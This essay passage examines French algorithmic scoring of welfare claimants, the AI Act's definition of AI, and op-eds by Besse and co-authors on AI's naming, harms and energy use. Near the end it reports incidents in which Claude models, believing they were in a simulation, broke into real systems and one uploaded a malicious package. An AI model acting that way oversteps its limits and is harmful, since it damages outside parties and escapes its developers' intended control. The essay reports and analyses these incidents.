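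CNAF (2025) recorded in the minutes of its ethics committee that dropping sensitive variables supported the conclusion that there was no direct discrimination. This is reasonable, but it has little bearing on indirect discrimination, which the agency examined separately. It looked at which groups were over-represented among the highest scores and concluded that the criteria served a legitimate aim and were necessary, given its limited staff. The section of the January note that reports this conclusion gives no rates by group, so an outside reader cannot calculate disparate impact from it.

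The agency intends to monitor which groups its inspectors check too often or too rarely. It will also track how many checks find an overpayment, but it does not list that figure by group. Without that breakdown, one cannot tell whether single mothers, for example, face more checks because their files contain more errors or because the model overestimates their risk.

CNAF defends itself partly by pointing out that its previous model led to only 166,000 of 31.5 million checks in 2024, under 1%. These made up 46% of on-the-spot checks, however, which are much more intrusive. The agency also argues that random selection would mean more checks on households with no income, because they make fewer mistakes than households with low, irregular earnings. But in notes that CNAF (2025) published, an ethics working group advising the agency warned of a high risk of litigation over such models across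 Europe, and concluded that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate on random checks.

In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged CNAF's scoring algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more joined in January 2026. According to the coalition's joint statement, *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (Syndicat des avocats de France, 2026), the algorithm processes data on more than 32 million people to produce over 13 million scores a month. The organisations call this disproportionate. They also allege indirect discrimination, and direct discrimination against women through the targeting of single-parent families.

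Their other main argument is that the score breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on purely automated decisions. CNAF answers that inspectors see a ranked list, also use other information and may depart from the ranking. However, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The result may therefore depend on how often inspectors actually depart from the ranking. The Défenseure des droits, in a report published on the government site Vie publique, notes that court rulings and research have raised similar doubts about human involvement in decisions that officials describe as only partly automated.

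The coalition's most useful evidence was a 2025 study by CNAF itself, which the coalition obtained. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the study recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects and covers both the new model and the 2018 one, which was in use when the case began. In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits also sent the court observations which, the coalition says, confirmed the discrimination. La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the 2018 model's code in late January 2026 and had not received it when it filed its February brief. The coalition then expected a public hearing in the spring.

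All of this happened without the AI Act. Once its duties apply, CNAF, as a public body, would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before adopting a new high-risk model, and the Défenseure could demand the model's documentation. But the 2024 text set a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use. The Act lists AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but CNAF could argue that its score only selects files for a check and that an inspector decides the rest.

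It might even argue that the score is not AI. The 2021 draft listed statistical methods, but the final definition does not, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some uses of logistic regression from it. The guidelines are not binding, and a risk score trained on 12,000 files may well still count as AI. If it doesn't, the Act would not cover the kind of model that most clearly widened the gap between women and men in Besse's 2022 experiment.

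## Opinion pieces after ChatGPT, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while EU lawmakers were still working on the AI Act. By June 2023 the Commission, the Council and the Parliament each had their own version of the text and did not agree on a definition of AI. In the opinion piece *Oublions l'« intelligence artificielle » !* (2023) ("Let's forget 'artificial intelligence'!"), published in Le Point on 27 June, Besse and five co-authors proposed that the law stop using the term. Four of the co-authors worked in law, and the fifth was the roboticist Raja Chatila.

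The article begins with a case that its authors call not entirely fictional. Khadija and Nicolas have just earned the same degree and apply to the same large company. Khadija is married with a child, lives in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor area north of Paris, and lists oriental dance among her hobbies. Nicolas lives with his partner in the wealthy 7th arrondissement and plays volleyball. Only Nicolas gets an interview. Khadija then learns that the recruiters used software "based on AI".

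French law forbids employers from rejecting someone because of sex, origin, family situation or place of residence, so Khadija could have several grounds for complaint. But she and Nicolas would make a poor paired test, because their files differ in all these respects at once.

The authors used the case to ask whether the software would count as AI under the future regulation. A broad definition would protect more people, while a narrow one, limited to recent techniques such as machine learning, would leave out anyone harmed by older software. They asked whether the law should accept leaving those people unprotected. They didn't answer, but objected to debating the question in terms of "artificial intelligence" at all.

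The phrase "artificial intelligence", they wrote, had spread since the 1950s through marketing that played on a likeness to humans. They asked readers whether they would accept a difficult lawsuit or a complex diagnosis that rested only on "mathematical or statistical processing", and then to replace those words with "artificial intelligence". They suggested that people who would refuse under the first wording might be enchanted by the second. Without the phrase, they expected, everyone would see a computer system that people had designed and were responsible for.

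They took their replacement term, "système algorithmique d'aide à la décision" (algorithmic decision-support system), from an April 2022 opinion by France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH. They followed the example of the legal term "land motor vehicle", which covers cars, lorries and motorcycles without requiring lawyers to discuss the hovering vehicles in *Star Wars* or the flying ones in *Blade Runner*.

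### Khadija's case under the adopted definition

The AI Act kept the term "AI" but defined it without comparison to the human mind. Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the main criterion, and the preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

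If the company's supplier had trained the software on past hiring decisions, the software would be a high-risk AI system, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. If a personnel manager had instead written a rule that takes ten points off any applicant who lives more than 15 kilometres from the office, a program applying that rule would probably fall outside the Act, even if it also rejected Khadija. She could still use discrimination law and the GDPR, but she would lose the Act's right to an explanation. The best argument for the term in Le Point is that it covers both programs.

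It is too narrow in other respects. A chatbot that writes an essay isn't helping anyone with a particular decision, but the Act's definition covers such a chatbot through the word "content". The word "support" is also risky because it assumes that a person makes the decision, and CNAF and its opponents disagree about that in the benefits case.

The vehicle comparison is weaker than it first appears. France's highest civil court had to rule in 2004 that a ride-on lawnmower was a land motor vehicle, even though an engine is easy to see. Nobody can tell by looking whether a program infers, and the Commission's guidelines did not settle the question, so the authors were right to expect long arguments about the definition. Their term would have avoided this argument, but only because it is broader. Lawmakers could have made "AI system" just as broad, and the 2021 draft came close, since it also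 covered systems based on expert rules.

### Whether the wording matters

There is some evidence for the enchantment described above. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people about a system identified only by one of ten names, among them "artificial intelligence", "decision support system" and "sophisticated statistical model". In a second experiment, 622 people read short stories about software that made decisions at work, for instance in hiring, and the name again varied. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how far they trusted it. Langer and colleagues pointed out that anyone could choose a name to steer opinion. A company might well prefer "decision support system", for example, because it sounds harmless.

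Le Point's main claim was about responsibility, and the evidence for it is thinner. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports an experiment in which 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version said that Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended a dangerous cure, while the other presented the program as the company's tool. Students with little experience of AI assigned the program more responsibility in the first version. In the statistical model, this wording also appeared to reduce the responsibility assigned to the company. However, the raw averages barely differed. On a scale of 100, the program scored 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. The company scored 72 and 69, so its average was slightly higher in the first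 version, contrary to the model's estimate.

Both versions used the term "A.I.", so the experiment tested the effect of the grammar but not of the name. A newspaper would hide the employer just as well by writing "the decision-support system rejected Khadija" as by writing "the AI rejected Khadija".

Chatila has since taken a milder position. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review he co-authored, still warns that the name "artificial intelligence" invites comparison with living minds. But it uses the name throughout, and accepts words such as "reasoning" as shorthand if the writer makes clear what the system has been shown to do. This approach is easier to put into practice than banning the name, which is now in EU law.

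### From bias to a critique of technology

Besse's May 2024 piece for La Croix, written with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier and the journalist Juliette Duquesne, covers far more subjects. His established ones, the unreliable prediction of behaviour and discrimination in hiring, credit and justice, take up one paragraph. The rest is about share trading, dating apps, pollution and the effect of machines on human character. In his earlier slides on everyday AI, Besse had excluded the technological singularity from his subject, but here he and his co-authors raise the idea of a machine takeover to dismiss it. The piece gives no figure for any of the harms it describes, although his academic papers gave ratios and confidence intervals. Readers can't tell which of the three wrote which passage.

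Others in France made the same connections. In February 2025 more than twenty organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, signed *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* in Le Monde, calling for resistance to the mass deployment of AI on human, social and environmental grounds.

Besnier and colleagues argued that the first danger was that people would become machines by dealing with machines all day. People simplify their language to suit the interfaces of shops and public services. Freire and colleagues discuss a similar worry, which they call mechanomorphism, that people who attribute human traits to machines may start to see other people as machines. They have no measurements of this, but they describe better evidence that people defer to AI. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people took a reasoning test with an AI assistant available.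 Faulty advice made their answers worse than those of people without an assistant, and consulting the assistant raised their confidence even when it was wrong. The experiments show people giving up their own judgment, but they do not show that people's language is getting poorer.

The argument about individuality is closer to Besse's field. The authors wrote that building an AI system means selecting, cleaning and labelling partial records of the past, then looking for the strongest statistical relations and neglecting the rest. A trained program gives the same score to any two people with the same facts on file, however different they are in other ways. The readable decision tree that Besse fitted to census data in 2022 is an extreme case, since it sorted 45,000 people into about ten groups and made a single prediction for each.

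A random forest makes much finer distinctions than a short rule does, but nobody can read it. Besse had long asked for rules that a bank could explain to its customers, and a rule short enough to explain has to ignore most of the differences between them, much as a clerk with a paper form does. Some of the loss of individuality that he regretted in La Croix therefore comes from the transparency he wanted.

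The passage on finance is weaker. Computers trade shares within microseconds, which makes markets more liquid and, according to the authors, encourages investors to think only of the short term. They believed algorithms had extended this liquidity to all of society, so that people can find even a romantic partner nearby at any moment. This is an analogy, and it has little to do with AI in particular, because a trading program can follow fixed rules and a dating app needs only a list of users and their locations.

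### Whether talk of a takeover distracts from present harms

Besnier and colleagues wrote that debates about when machines will overtake humans were disconnected from reality and distracted from less visible dangers. Many critics had already made the same complaint, including the editors of *Nature* in a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

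Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely. The one exception was in the second experiment, where the rating for how serious immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which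 was larger.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them forget the present. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, regulators and research funders, who have limited time and money. Participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas the La Croix piece complained about years of public debate.

The most obvious setback for Besse's cause since then was the European Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission cited late technical standards and the burden on companies, not fear of superintelligence. The La Croix piece itself blames lobbying for weakening the law.

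People who take loss of control seriously usually deny that one has to choose between that concern and present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result and advises readers to presume that claims that one worry distracts from another are false. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns more directly, arguing that present social and political harms can make other threats to humanity worse. Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about the present. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, while jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern.

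They had a stronger reply after the events of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

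None of this was a takeover, and human error let the models out, which fits the emphasis on human responsibility in Le Point. But the models attacked real systems, which their developer had not intended. The La Croix piece closes by calling the control of AI a subject for science fiction, and that description no longer holds after these incidents. The incidents were also present harms, so they don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute.

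On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The agreement he wants would cover human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Besse had also asked for independent checks, on hiring and credit software. Such checks would serve both men's aims only if inspectors examined ordinary software as well as the most powerful models, and a government short of inspectors might well start with the most powerful models.

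### The brains of London taxi drivers

To show that dependence on machines affects the brain, Besnier and colleagues wrote that London taxi drivers who use a map have a more developed hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, than those who use GPS. They added that GPS causes this region to atrophy over time. None of the three studies they cited compared these two groups of drivers.

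*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study in which Ishikawa and colleagues sent 66 people on foot to find places in a city. Those with a GPS phone walked further, stopped more often and later drew poorer maps of the routes than those with a paper map. The researchers suggested that this was partly because the technology was unfamiliar and the screen was small.

For *Cognitive mapping style relates to posterior–anterior hippocampal volume ratio*, Brunec, Robin and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of 58 young adults in Toronto and London. People who said they relied more on mental maps tended to have a larger rear part of the right hippocampus relative to the front. The correlation was 0.40, so one measure accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. There was no significant relationship on the left side. The researchers warned against inferring a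 cause from such data.

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, come closest to the idea. They showed 24 people films of walks through Soho. Activity in the rear of the right hippocampus followed the changing number of streets open to participants when they had to find the way, but not when the researchers told them which button to press. Being told which button to press resembles following a GPS, but the finding concerns brain activity during a film, not the size of the hippocampus or its atrophy.

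The famous finding about taxi drivers comes from a different study, *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011), which followed 79 trainees who were learning the city's roughly 25,000 streets. The rear of the hippocampus grew in the 39 who qualified and were scanned again, but not in 20 who failed or in a control group. So intensive learning can enlarge the region, but it doesn't follow that GPS shrinks it in people who never had such training.

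A more modest claim would have had some support. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, found that among 50 drivers, those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more. That sample is very small, and the tests measured memory rather than brain size. *How is GPS used?* (2024) reviews similar correlations and the uncertainty about their cause, since people with a poor sense of direction may use GPS more. In a 2025 study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, heavier GPS users were less confident in their sense of direction but did not perform worse on navigation tests.

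The sentence in La Croix is therefore wrong, even though Besse, who co-signed the piece, had spent years asking others to document their claims. GPS is also an odd example for an article on AI, because a program can find the shortest route through a street network using fixed rules, without learning from data.

### Energy and the race for size

According to Besnier and colleagues, the race to build ever larger models has no goal, and so no limit except the available data and what the planet can bear. The models in question are mostly foundation models, which developers train on very broad data so that others can build many applications on them. A common rule of thumb shows why size is expensive:

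C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D the number of word fragments in the training text. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times as many operations. Energy use rises by less if newer chips do more operations per unit of energy, but chips have to improve very fast to offset the increase.

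The AI Act uses C to identify the most powerful models. It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and requires the developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit the model's size. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

The authors also wrote that the Act took no account of the environment, which is not quite right. Developers of foundation models must record each model's known or estimated energy consumption and show it to the authorities on request, although most openly released models are exempt. The Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy that high-risk systems use. By August 2028 it must also report on progress towards energy-efficient foundation models and consider whether binding measures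 are necessary. Until then, companies may sign voluntary codes on sustainability. The Act doesn't cap consumption or oblige developers to publish their energy figures, so the complaint is a fair judgment of its likely effect.

Later figures on electricity support the La Croix article. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, slightly more than France uses in a year (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, Enlit World, April 2026). Under governments' stated policies, the agency now expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). These two figures imply growth of about 16% a year. The word "exponential" in La Croix is accurate for growth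 at a steady rate like this.

These figures exclude the manufacture of chips, sensors and other equipment, which the authors considered the largest source of digital pollution. The figures also do not translate directly into emissions, since a data centre on France's largely nuclear grid emits far less carbon than one that runs on gas.

The agency's outlook partly supports the authors on the limits of the race. Growth is running into physical constraints, though for now these are slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can currently supply and will not complete them all.
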